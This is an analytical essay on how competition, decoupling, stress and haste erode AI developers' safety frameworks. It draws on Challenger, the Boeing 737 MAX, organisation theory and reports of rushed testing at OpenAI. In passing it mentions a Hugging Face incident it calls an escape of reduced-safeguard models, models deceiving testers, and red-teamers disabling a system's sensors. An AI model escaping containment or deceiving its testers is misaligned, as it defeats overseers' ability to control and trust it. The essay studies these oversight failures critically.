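Production pressure is pressure to deliver on time and within budget, which makes safety work look like delay. Barkett and colleagues point to competition among a handful of developers and to the rivalry between the United States and China. There is ample evidence of this pressure. They also claim that people who argue for caution at AI companies now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. For this they cite the race model by Armstrong and colleagues and other general writing on competition in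 AI, but none of these works is based on observing how a company decides on a release. OpenAI's rule that dangerous models need safeguards before release puts the burden on those who want to release, at least on paper.

The second mechanism is false assurance from past success. The space shuttle seemed safe after 24 missions without a disaster, even though a shuttle with a 4% chance of disaster on every flight would have had about a 38% chance of completing that many. Past success should reassure an AI developer even less, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. Barkett and colleagues argue that every release without a catastrophe still makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next.

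Their most direct evidence is public testimony from former staff, several of whom describe standards eroding over a series of releases without visible failures. These are first-hand accounts of the process in question, but the three witnesses Barkett and colleagues name all worked at OpenAI, and people who resign in protest are not a representative sample. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that OpenAI's precautions were weaker than they seemed, but it doesn't show normalisation, because OpenAI responded by adding monitoring and later held back a model, whereas NASA kept flying after finding eroded O-rings. A developer coming to treat such escapes as routine would be a clearer sign of normalisation.

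The evidence for structural secrecy is the weakest. Barkett and colleagues note that safety teams, product teams and leaders have different incentives and information, and that safety researchers have resigned because their companies put products first. But if a researcher resigns because leaders heard a warning and rejected it, that is not structural secrecy, which requires the warning to lose its meaning as it is passed up the organisation. For example, Larkfield's testers might measure a ratio of 1.9, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 2.6, and the summary for the chief executive might report only "below the threshold of 2.0". Something like this may well happen at real developers, but Barkett and colleagues do not document a case.

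They think the fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, is perhaps the most advanced in AI. They compare it to the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. To compete quickly with a new Airbus, Boeing had put larger engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Certifying the plane as a variant of the 737 also spared airlines costly simulator training for their pilots. The larger engines affected the plane's handling, so Boeing added MCAS, a program that could push the nose down to compensate.

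MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had left much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees acting as its representatives. According to a Congressional investigation, FAA managers also overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

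AI developers likewise write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. The published frameworks confirm much of this, so it is the best documented of the four parallels. "Erosion" is the wrong word for it, though, because AI never had a regulator comparable to the FAA, which had certified aircraft for decades before it came to rely on Boeing. California's Senate Bill 53 and the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised would also add oversight. Boeing is a poor example of unintended drift, too. Barkett and colleagues write that its engineers knew the risks and that its culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure, which fits the amoral calculator explanation.

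### How far the evidence reaches

Barkett and colleagues cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as finding consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry it examined. The review covers 33 studies from fields including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare. It describes, for example, train drivers who pass so many warning signals that they stop reacting to them, and clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors early to free the operating theatre. Production pressure appears in 11 of the 14 healthcare studies, but the gradual loss of a sense of danger appears in only three. That loss appears in eight of the nine studies from energy and the process industries.

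The review gives the theory less support than Barkett and colleagues suggest. Sedlar and colleagues found the phenomenon in every industry, which is unsurprising because they searched for papers that used the terms "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization". They acknowledge that most of the papers are conceptual or rely on accident reports and case studies, that one researcher did all the coding, and that nobody has tested the model they built from these papers. Many of the papers also describe people breaking rules, such as a nurse skipping a required scan, whereas Vaughan found that NASA's engineers followed theirs. The review also found that a new protective measure can make staff feel invulnerable and encourage them to take more shortcuts, which bears directly on AI safety frameworks.

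Barkett and colleagues accept that people usually recognise normalised deviance only after a disaster. Beforehand, accepting an anomaly looks like sound judgement, and often it is. NASA had accepted anomalies in many parts of the shuttle, and two of them, involving the O-rings and the foam, each destroyed a shuttle. An inspector looking for accepted anomalies in 1985 would have found far too many to act on. Revisions to AI policies are similarly hard to judge, because they are consistent with both drift and learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to distinguish the two by whether changes follow competitors' moves or new safety information.

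Some signs that an organisation is accepting greater risk may be measurable before an accident. Sedlar and colleagues cite a study by Robin Dillon and others, which found that NASA staff reported fewer and fewer anomalies in the years before each shuttle disaster. Dillon's team interpreted the decline as a sign that staff had stopped regarding familiar faults as anomalies, though it could also mean that there were fewer faults.

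NASA knew to a thousandth of an inch how much rubber a worn seal had lost. Nobody can measure an AI model's tendency to deceive its testers that precisely, and researchers often disagree over whether a strange answer is a fault at all. Barkett and colleagues think this makes drift more likely, since people cannot correct problems they don't notice. The lack of agreed measures also makes their theory harder to apply. Vaughan could show that NASA had moved away from its own standard, but it is unclear what a developer has drifted from if no standard exists.

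AI developers are also unusually aware of the danger. They employ safety researchers, publish papers on how oversight fails, and in some cases warn the public about their own products. The Columbia accident suggests that awareness alone doesn't stop an organisation from accepting more risk, since NASA came to accept foam strikes on the shuttle even after a Presidential Commission and Vaughan's book had examined the Challenger accident.

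### Organisations that stayed safe

Disaster research is biased because it starts from organisations that failed. In the 1980s Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which had far fewer accidents than the danger of their work would suggest. These included American air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets land about a minute apart on a short, crowded deck, and the crew is mostly young and constantly changing. The pressure to keep flying is intense, but even the most junior sailor on deck may halt operations if they see a danger.

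In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe the habits that such organisations share. Staff treat small failures as information about the whole system, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank. In one example, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. His commander halted flying on the ship and sent aircraft already in the air to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool. The next day he praised the sailor in front of the others, which taught the crew that reporting was right even when it stopped all flying.

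If the high-reliability school is right, production pressure need not lead to drift. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is far more pessimistic. Perrow began from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition. He argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can foresee (interactive complexity) and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in (tight coupling). In his view, good management may make these accidents rarer but can't eliminate them, and every added safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest.

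In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons during the Cold War and concluded that Perrow's fitted the record better. The military had spent heavily on safety and no weapon had ever exploded by accident, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school, but the archives contained a long series of near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence of a military base, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing. Sagan added that the military often failed to learn from such events because the people involved had reasons to play them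 down.

La Porte objected that Sagan had misrepresented his group, which had described how some organisations achieve reliability but had never promised that good organisation would rule out accidents. With that correction, the two schools are closer than they first appear. An AI developer could easily copy some of what a carrier does, such as the commander's praise for the sailor, but the crew's experience is harder to copy. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, so it learns what normal operation looks like. An AI developer replaces its main product every few months with one whose abilities it is still discovering.

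## The view that safety policies are kept apart from the daily work

NASA's engineers followed their safety rules while their idea of an acceptable risk shifted, but in other organisations the rules may never have governed the work. Sociologists call this decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and its actual work. On this view, a safety policy that seems to collapse under pressure may have had little influence from the start, and the pressure only made that visible.

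### Rules adopted for outsiders

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many departments, procedures and written policies exist because the public, the law and the professions expect a proper organisation to have them, and not because they help to coordinate the work, as most theorists then assumed. They called these expectations "myths", since people take them for granted without checking whether they improve results. An organisation that meets them gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive, even if it gets no better at its job. For example, as safety and pollution became public issues with their own professions and programmes, organisations hired the professionals and adopted the programmes.

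The adopted rules then interfere with the daily work, because they are general while the work is full of special cases, and because rules from different outsiders conflict. An organisation could reject the rules, but it would lose support. It could admit that it does not follow them, but it would lose the legitimacy it wanted. Strict inspection would only put the inconsistencies on record. So managers delegate to professionals and stop looking closely, goals become vague, and measures of results disappear. For example, Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

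Suppose Larkfield's framework requires a six-week test before every release, and customers and officials welcome it. The product group ships 26 updates a year, but the testers can complete only four full tests in that time. Engineers begin to label most updates "minor", a category the framework doesn't mention, and the testers examine the four largest. The head of safety truthfully reports that all four tests went well. The chief executive, who has never seen the list of updates, tells the board that the framework is working. The other 22 updates go out without the test, though nobody has lied or decided to ignore the policy.

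Meyer and Rowan stress that people can take part in this honestly. They assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly and avoid questions that would embarrass them. The confidence this creates is "in no way fraudulent", because committed staff also work informally to make things turn out well. Practice can therefore be better than policy as well as worse. For example, a tester at Larkfield might catch a danger that isn't mentioned in any document.

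The theory predicts wide gaps between policy and practice where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a carmaker cannot rely on appearances for long. AI models, like schools, are harder to judge. Users can see how well a model writes code, but not how much it would help someone trying to make a pathogen. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper but differ in practice. METR found many common elements in twelve safety frameworks, which fits the first half of that prediction. But a simpler explanation is that the Seoul signatories had all promised to publish the same kind of document.

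### Organised hypocrisy

The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson (1986) claims in *Organizing for Inconsistencies* that when outsiders want incompatible things, organisations reflect the conflict in what they say, decide and produce. They can satisfy one group with a statement and another with a product. His later book, *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), is about how an organisation's ideology and actions can systematically conflict in ways that benefit its legitimacy and survival.

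An AI developer pressed by investors to move fast and by regulators to be cautious could publish a strict framework, set up a review committee, and still release its model on the date the investors expect. Brunsson also describes organisations that create subunits with conflicting aims. In such a company, the safety team and the product team can both be sincere even though the company as a whole is inconsistent.

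The subtitle of the 1986 article lists hypocrisy among the "substitutes for action". If that is right, a firm promise may satisfy the people demanding safety and so reduce the pressure to do anything more. On the competition view, Larkfield would keep its promise if it had no rivals. Brunsson's argument gives no reason to expect this, because a monopolist also has to answer to people who want incompatible things.

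### Policies that staff follow to little effect

Organisations find it harder to ignore their own policies when outsiders demand transparency. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that another gap, between means and ends, has become more common and more consequential. Staff carry out the policy, but it does little for its intended purpose.

Larkfield could hire more testers and run its six-week test on all 26 updates. But if the model had meanwhile learned to operate laboratory equipment by itself, the test would still cover only its advice to volunteers. Every update would pass and the compliance record would be perfect, although nobody would have measured the new danger.

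According to Bromley and Powell, when organisations try to monitor work whose effect on the goal is unclear, their internal structures become more complex, reform never ends, and resources move away from their main goals. AI safety frameworks are likely to have these consequences, because the catastrophes they address have not happened and nobody can check whether a given threshold would prevent one. California's Senate Bill 53 makes frameworks binding, which should narrow the gap between policy and practice, but it cannot ensure that a framework tests for the right things.

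Once the theory also covers decoupling between means and ends, almost any conduct will fit it, because a faithfully followed policy may count as evidence of decoupling as well as an ignored one. Anyone who claims that a developer follows its policy to no effect therefore needs separate evidence that the policy misses its aim, such as a dangerous ability in a model that had passed every test.

### Why decoupling is not ethics washing

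Critics of AI companies often accuse them of "ethics washing". *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) uses the journalist Khari Johnson's definition of the term, "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest" in AI systems that work for everyone. The accusation implies that a company knows it cares less than it claims, but decoupling can also occur without bad faith.

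In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) examined whether firms separate policy from practice deliberately or without planning to, using 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures did so in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without company-wide coordination, some gaps were intentional and others emerged unplanned, so an outsider cannot infer the motive from the gap alone.

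The right remedy depends on why a company's safety policy is separate from the daily work. Public exposure may shame a company that wrote its policy for show. At Larkfield, where the policy is sincere but the testers have time for only four tests a year, exposure might just produce a better-written policy. The testers there need more staff or the authority to hold back an update.

Governments may play a part in keeping safety policies apart from daily work. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game*, an article on decoupling theory, argues that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only as a ceremony. The loose wording of the Seoul pledge on resources could be an example. But negotiators also choose vague words to get agreement, and sixteen companies would not have agreed on precise ones.

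### What staff say about their work

The best evidence on decoupling in AI companies comes from interviews with people who work on "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Most worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology and consulting companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without that focus and gave an outside perspective. The team also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

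Few interviewees described open hostility. Product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but three features of the companies repeatedly made that difficult.

Product launches took priority, and managers set their dates to satisfy investors. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training the model, when changes were expensive. One woman, whom Ali and colleagues call Kate, learned to avoid the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offer to help make "a better product". A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms.

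Ethics was also hard to measure in companies that rewarded measurable results. One intern had to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm, but he never saw strong enough evidence. When ethics staff recommended software for checking how a model treats different groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no agreed answer.

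Finally, frequent reorganisations destroyed knowledge and working relationships. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Ethics staff depended on such relationships because they had little formal authority. (OpenAI's safety staff have also been through several reorganisations, though that alone doesn't show that they suffered in the same way.)

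Ali and colleagues conclude that the risk falls on individuals. One man, whom they call Dave, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch, and he had no protection if he had to become a whistleblower. Interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds faced this pressure more often. A small minority described a better system, in which a compulsory assessment at the start of a project sent sensitive products to a committee for approval, and they mostly liked it.

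These accounts fit decoupling better than ethics washing. One interviewee pointed out that her team would not have existed without some support from the company's leaders. However, the sample has a bias. Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in organisational barriers, which tends to make people talk about barriers. Many others declined to take part, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, and their experience may have been better or worse. A small check suggests that the isolation was real. When Ali's team asked ten product managers at large technology firms about responsible AI teams, six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company.

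Other researchers had already linked the problem to how companies are organised. In 2021, Bogdana Rakova and others stressed that responsible AI policies take effect only when an organisation's structure matches its daily practice.

### Testing at the last moment

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines red teaming, which is closer to the tests in a safety framework and means attacking an AI model on purpose to find out how it can cause harm. The study interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with those who did. Several participants were university researchers. Eleven said that red teaming began only after the software was finished, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. Finding a serious problem that late threatened the launch.

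One tester recalled that by the fifth day his boss had hinted that the defending team should win. Another was attacking an AI system for weather forecasts when his team got into the underlying system and paused its sensors. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it. The company had adopted red teaming but would not accept an inconvenient result. Its leaders, who had earlier thought some of the team's fake disaster warnings might make good publicity, angrily told the testers to stop.

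Some interviewees described work that fits the gap between means and ends. One expert checked whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. Testers can complete such a list and still miss harm that the chatbot expresses in other words.

An engineer at an online retailer, by contrast, said her company deliberately aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would probably go after the worst. Critics of ethics washing suspect companies of this behaviour, and it shows that good faith cannot be assumed either. But more than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and Chinese rules on forbidden content shaped what some of them looked for. Their accounts are therefore weak evidence about tests for biological or cyber risks at American developers.

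### More structure, still a low priority

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on responsible AI. About three-quarters of the studies (more than 120) reported that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. Responsible AI teams lacked staff and worked to deadlines and budgets set by product groups. Some employees said they had time only for superficial bias checks and feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

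Although three-quarters of the studies report this problem, the share of companies that have it could be different. Researchers may have interviewed staff at the same large firms many times, and studies that look for obstacles usually find some. But the complaint recurs from 2019 to 2025, across many job titles and several countries, so it is hard to dismiss as the grievance of a few unhappy employees.

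Deng and colleagues also found a change that counts against a simple version of the decoupling view. In the early studies, work on fairness depended on individual enthusiasts, and some developers discovered bias in their models by accident. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, regular testing procedures, internal audits and oversight committees. Some companies have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checks, and some now include documentation in employees' performance targets. In a rare follow-up, a researcher returned in 2023 to the 26 people she had interviewed in 2020, and they thought their field was taking AI ethics more seriously.

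The two findings are compatible, because a company can employ more people to work on responsible AI and still give them too little time. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company satisfies a regulator with committees and documents that change little. They cite Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law, which found that companies set up human-resources procedures and courts treated these as evidence of diligence, even where the underlying practices stayed the same.

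The growth in structure may also be a hopeful sign, because a company that creates a post for appearances may fill it with someone who takes it seriously. Ali and colleagues call such people "ethics entrepreneurs" and think they can sometimes bring practice back into line with policy. Staff also told researchers that they used existing and expected laws to get resources from their managers, sometimes before anyone enforced those laws. If so, even a symbolic policy can help its supporters change practice. Some of the apparent progress may come from sampling, though, because some recent studies interviewed fairness specialists, who are more likely than ordinary developers to report established procedures.

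The work is harder for start-ups, which lacked the dedicated teams of large companies. Their employees recognised the value of testing for bias or explaining a model's decisions, but the struggle to survive left little time for either. Decoupling and competition are difficult to separate in this case, because the need to survive in the market keeps safety policies out of the daily work.

### The missing laboratories

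Interviews can show how staff experience safety work, including when managers consult them and what happens after they object, but not whether the products became less safe. A hurried tester may still find a serious fault that a well-funded team would miss. Researchers would have to compare the products themselves to find out, and only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that research on corporate social responsibility needs to move from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to finding out what the programmes achieve.

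Most of the 161 studies also concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that make predictions or classify people, rather than the generative models that safety frameworks cover. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study. Very little of the interview evidence therefore comes from the safety staff whose policies matter most here.

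Those companies may be better or worse than the ones researchers have studied. They move at the pace of a start-up but have far more money, and their frameworks tie safety tests directly to release decisions. If OpenAI's own account of why it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra is right, safety standards have affected a core business decision at least once, so its policy is not fully decoupled from its work. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised could compare its framework directly with the daily work, provided they are free to publish what they find.

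## The view that stress and haste impair decisions

A safety policy that governs daily work can still fail if the people who apply it judge badly at critical moments. On this view, leaders who feel threatened, tired or short of time consider fewer options, overlook warnings they would normally notice, and fall back on habit, even though they care about safety as much as before.

If stress explains the decision, Larkfield's chief executive releases the unready model at midnight before the launch but would have held it back after a night's sleep, even with the same rivals and as much to lose by waiting. Rest and a later deadline would then lead her to keep promises she would otherwise break. If the cause is competition, even a month's reflection would not change her mind, because she would still lose more by waiting than by releasing the model.

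### Risk, habit and fatigue

In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand published a meta-analysis that combined 32 datasets covering 1,829 people. In each experiment, some participants were first put under stress, for example by giving a speech to unfriendly judges. Everyone then made decisions with uncertain outcomes, often in gambling games. On average, the stressed participants took more risks and made worse decisions than the others, but the difference was only 0.17 standard deviations. If half of all calm managers would release a borderline model, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 57% among stressed managers.

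Starcke and Brand found a somewhat larger effect (0.26) in games where taking risks was a losing strategy, and almost none (0.01) in other games. Purely physical stress, such as holding a hand in ice water, had no reliable effect. Psychological stress did, and the stress of running an AI company is mostly psychological, but a student gambling for small sums after giving a speech is only loosely comparable to an executive deciding on a release.

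Results from other experiments conflict even on the direction of the effect. Some experiments in *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* found that stress made men bolder and women more cautious, while others found that it made men more cautious or affected both sexes alike. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, participants chose between a certain win and a gamble, and those who had been under stress gambled less. One interpretation is that the certain win took less thought. If so, stress pushes people towards the easiest option, whether or not it is dangerous. That option is probably to launch if a company has already announced a launch date, but it may be to wait if every release needs a safety officer's signature.

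There is better evidence that stress makes thinking less flexible. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), another meta-analysis, found that it impaired working memory and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, made the stronger claim that stress replaces deliberate action with habit. Their participants learned which symbols brought them chocolate milk or orange juice, then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Afterwards, unstressed participants chose the symbol for the drink of the same flavour less often. Stressed participants chose it as often as before, although they no longer wanted the drink.

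Later experiments have failed to confirm this result. *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (Smeets, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and its 2010 follow-up with 80 and 95 people. Even the unstressed participants kept choosing the flavour they had just eaten, so the replications could not show whether stress makes people do so. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) used a different task, in which 129 people learned to press a particular key for each picture and then had to give responses that sometimes required the other key. Stressed participants reverted to the trained response no more than unstressed ones, and the study had a better than 99% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The claim that stressed leaders revert to habit is plausible, but it needs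 better evidence than these experiments provide.

Fatigue may matter more than stress of this kind. In 1999 Yvonne Harrison and James Horne had ten people play a business game that required them to revise their plans as the market changed. After about 32 hours without sleep, the players could still analyse a written argument, but they stuck to failing strategies and their results collapsed. An exhausted executive might likewise sound sensible in a meeting but fail to grasp that a new test result has changed the situation. A study of ten people cannot show how common this is, and unlike the players, most executives get some sleep before a launch.

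### The seminary students

The best-known experiment on haste took place at Princeton in December 1970. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked seminary students to prepare a short talk and then walk to the building next door to record it. An assistant told some students they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to spare. The experimenters had placed a man on the route, slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned as each student passed. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some form of help, compared with 45% of those sent straight over and 10% of those who were late.

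About half the students were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials walk past an injured man and a stranger stops to help. Several of them stepped over the man in the doorway on their way to give the talk. The kind of faith the students had did not predict whether they helped, either. If people at AI companies behave similarly, hiring staff who care about safety will do little good if the company keeps them in a hurry.

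Only 40 students took part, though. The published figures imply that five of the eight unhurried students and one of the ten late students helped, so two more helpers in the late group would have tripled its rate. The sample is also too small to show that thinking about the parable made no difference. Of the students who were about to speak on it, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, a gap that was not statistically significant but could easily be real.

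Darley and Batson also interviewed the students afterwards. Some of those in a hurry did not realise at the time that the man might need help. Others did, but decided to walk on and arrived looking anxious. These students were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, so Darley and Batson attributed their failure to stop to "conflict, rather than callousness". An engineer who cuts a safety test short may be in the same position, because colleagues and customers are waiting for the model. A checklist might help an engineer who would otherwise miss the danger, but one who has seen it and feels torn needs someone with the authority to move the deadline.

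### Threat rigidity

Groups usually make release decisions, and a group can either correct a tired member's mistake or make the same one together. In 1981 the organisation theorists Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that individuals, groups and organisations all tend to respond to threats by narrowing their attention, concentrating control in fewer hands and falling back on familiar responses, a tendency they called threat rigidity.

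Suppose a rival announces a better model a week before Larkfield's own launch. The chief executive replaces the eight-person release committee with three trusted managers, none of them a tester. They ask for one page of results instead of thirty. Then they decide to launch early, because that worked against the same rival last year.

Staw and his co-authors did not think such reactions were always mistaken. A practised response saves time and often works against a familiar threat. But it does harm when the threat is new, as it would be if Larkfield's model could do something dangerous that last year's could not.

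They built the theory from existing research, and later tests supported only part of it. When Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly put business students under threat in a management game in 1985, the groups used less information but did not centralise control. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas reported in 1991 that people under stress paid more attention to what their partners told them, even when they had the higher status. Psychologists have also found that people who face a loss often gamble to avoid it, whereas the theory predicts that they will fall back on familiar behaviour.

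OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how hard it is to test the theory on real companies. The monitoring it added after the Hugging Face attack was not a familiar response. But its merger of safety and research that summer could be read either as centralisation, which would support the theory, or as an ordinary reorganisation.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" in 1972 for what happens when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop examining their options. His main example was the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which President Kennedy and his advisers approved a landing of about 1,400 Cuban exiles that failed within three days. In Janis's model, groupthink is most likely in a close-knit group that is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a preferred solution, and is under stress from an outside threat. Its members come to feel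 invulnerable, put pressure on doubters and mistake silence for agreement. They then don't look for alternatives or plan for failure.

Experiments have given little support to Janis's groupthink model as a whole. Matie Flowers tested two parts of it in 1977 by giving teams a problem to solve and training their leaders either to invite discussion or to push their own solution early. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, as Janis would expect. But teams of friends did no worse than teams of strangers, although closeness is central to his model. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and concluded that much of the support came from case studies of famous decisions chosen because they had failed. Roderick Kramer later examined newly released records on the Bay of Pigs and argued that Kennedy's political worries explained the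 decision better than a desire for harmony.

Janis gave the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a counterexample. Many of the same advisers faced a far greater danger and, in his judgement, decided well. Kennedy had changed how they worked by asking them to question everything, bringing in outside experts and staying away from some meetings so that they would speak freely. If Janis was right, procedure can protect a group's decisions even under extreme stress.

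Groupthink seems a poor explanation for the best-documented dispute over hurried testing, which took place at OpenAI in 2024, even though staff at AI companies share a mission and often work closely together. Employees complained openly, and several current and former employees later signed a public letter about the freedom to warn of risks. Management may have ignored them, but groupthink should have prevented much of this open dissent.

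### Groups with little time

Steven Karau and Janice Kelly proposed a more modest account in 1992, in which a group under time pressure concentrates on whatever seems most important for finishing the task and neglects the rest. This can help by saving time, but it does harm if the neglected information matters. In a 1999 study, they found that time pressure could improve or worsen a group's decision, depending partly on what its members preferred before they met.

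Suppose five people at Larkfield meet to decide on a release. They all know the same three reasons to go ahead: the customers are waiting, the filters are installed and the main test went well. Each also knows one reason to delay that the other four have not heard. In two hours, they might discuss all eight points and find five against the release and three in favour. In fifteen minutes, they will probably discuss the three points they all know and approve the release, without anyone suppressing a doubt.

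Safety frameworks are partly a defence against this. If Larkfield has decided in advance that nine forbidden answers per thousand attempts means no release, nobody has to decide again at the end of a long day. Vague wording removes much of that protection. A framework under which managers "may consider" a delay leaves them to make the judgement under pressure, when they are least likely to make it well.

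### When experience helps

Many people decide well in far more stressful conditions than a product launch. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked experienced fire commanders how they made their hardest decisions. Most had not compared any options, though Klein had expected them to compare at least two. They recognised a familiar kind of situation, thought of a response, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan; otherwise they acted. One lieutenant ordered his crew out of a burning house because the fire felt wrong. The room was too hot and too quiet, and water had little effect. Moments later the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he had not known existed.

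Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often confident intuition is wrong. He and Klein tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right. Intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the available signs to indicate what will happen next, and the expert has had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not.

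Decisions to release AI models mostly don't meet either condition. Models change so much between releases that the signs that mattered last time may no longer be useful. Feedback is also slow, and a company that holds a model back never learns whether releasing it would have done harm. As with the shuttle's early flights, people can learn little from a run of good outcomes. If one release in a hundred leads to a serious incident, Larkfield's chief executive has an 82% chance of approving twenty releases without seeing an incident, and she would then feel experienced without having learned to tell a dangerous release from a safe one.

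Some people at an AI company are better placed to develop reliable intuitions. A tester who tries to extract forbidden answers finds out within minutes whether an attack has worked, and can make thousands of attempts a year. Kahneman and Klein point out that a professional can have expertise in some tasks and none in others, so a tester's sense that a filter is weak may deserve trust even when the same tester's forecast of how criminals will use the model does not. People can also learn quickly from accidents. The Hugging Face attack involved models running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It gave clear feedback, but mainly about how to contain models during tests, and a single incident does not provide repeated practice.

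Kahneman and Klein also agreed on the value of a technique Klein calls the premortem. Before a group commits to a plan, its members imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed disastrously, and each spends a few minutes writing down why. At the hurried Larkfield meeting, a premortem might have brought out the five reasons for delay that only one person knew.

### Shortened tests at OpenAI

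In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, and OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. According to three unnamed people, some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

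OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that it was "not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. The company promised to allow more time in future.

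Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting even less time. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the report, in which eight people familiar with the matter said staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 but allowed only days for o3, a newer and more capable model. A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* thought the company should be "more cautious, not less" at this stage.

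OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is reasonable as far as it goes, because a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks. But automation does not address another complaint, that OpenAI had specially trained only older, less capable models to test how much they could help someone misuse biology. The Decoder noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how newer models would perform on such a test.

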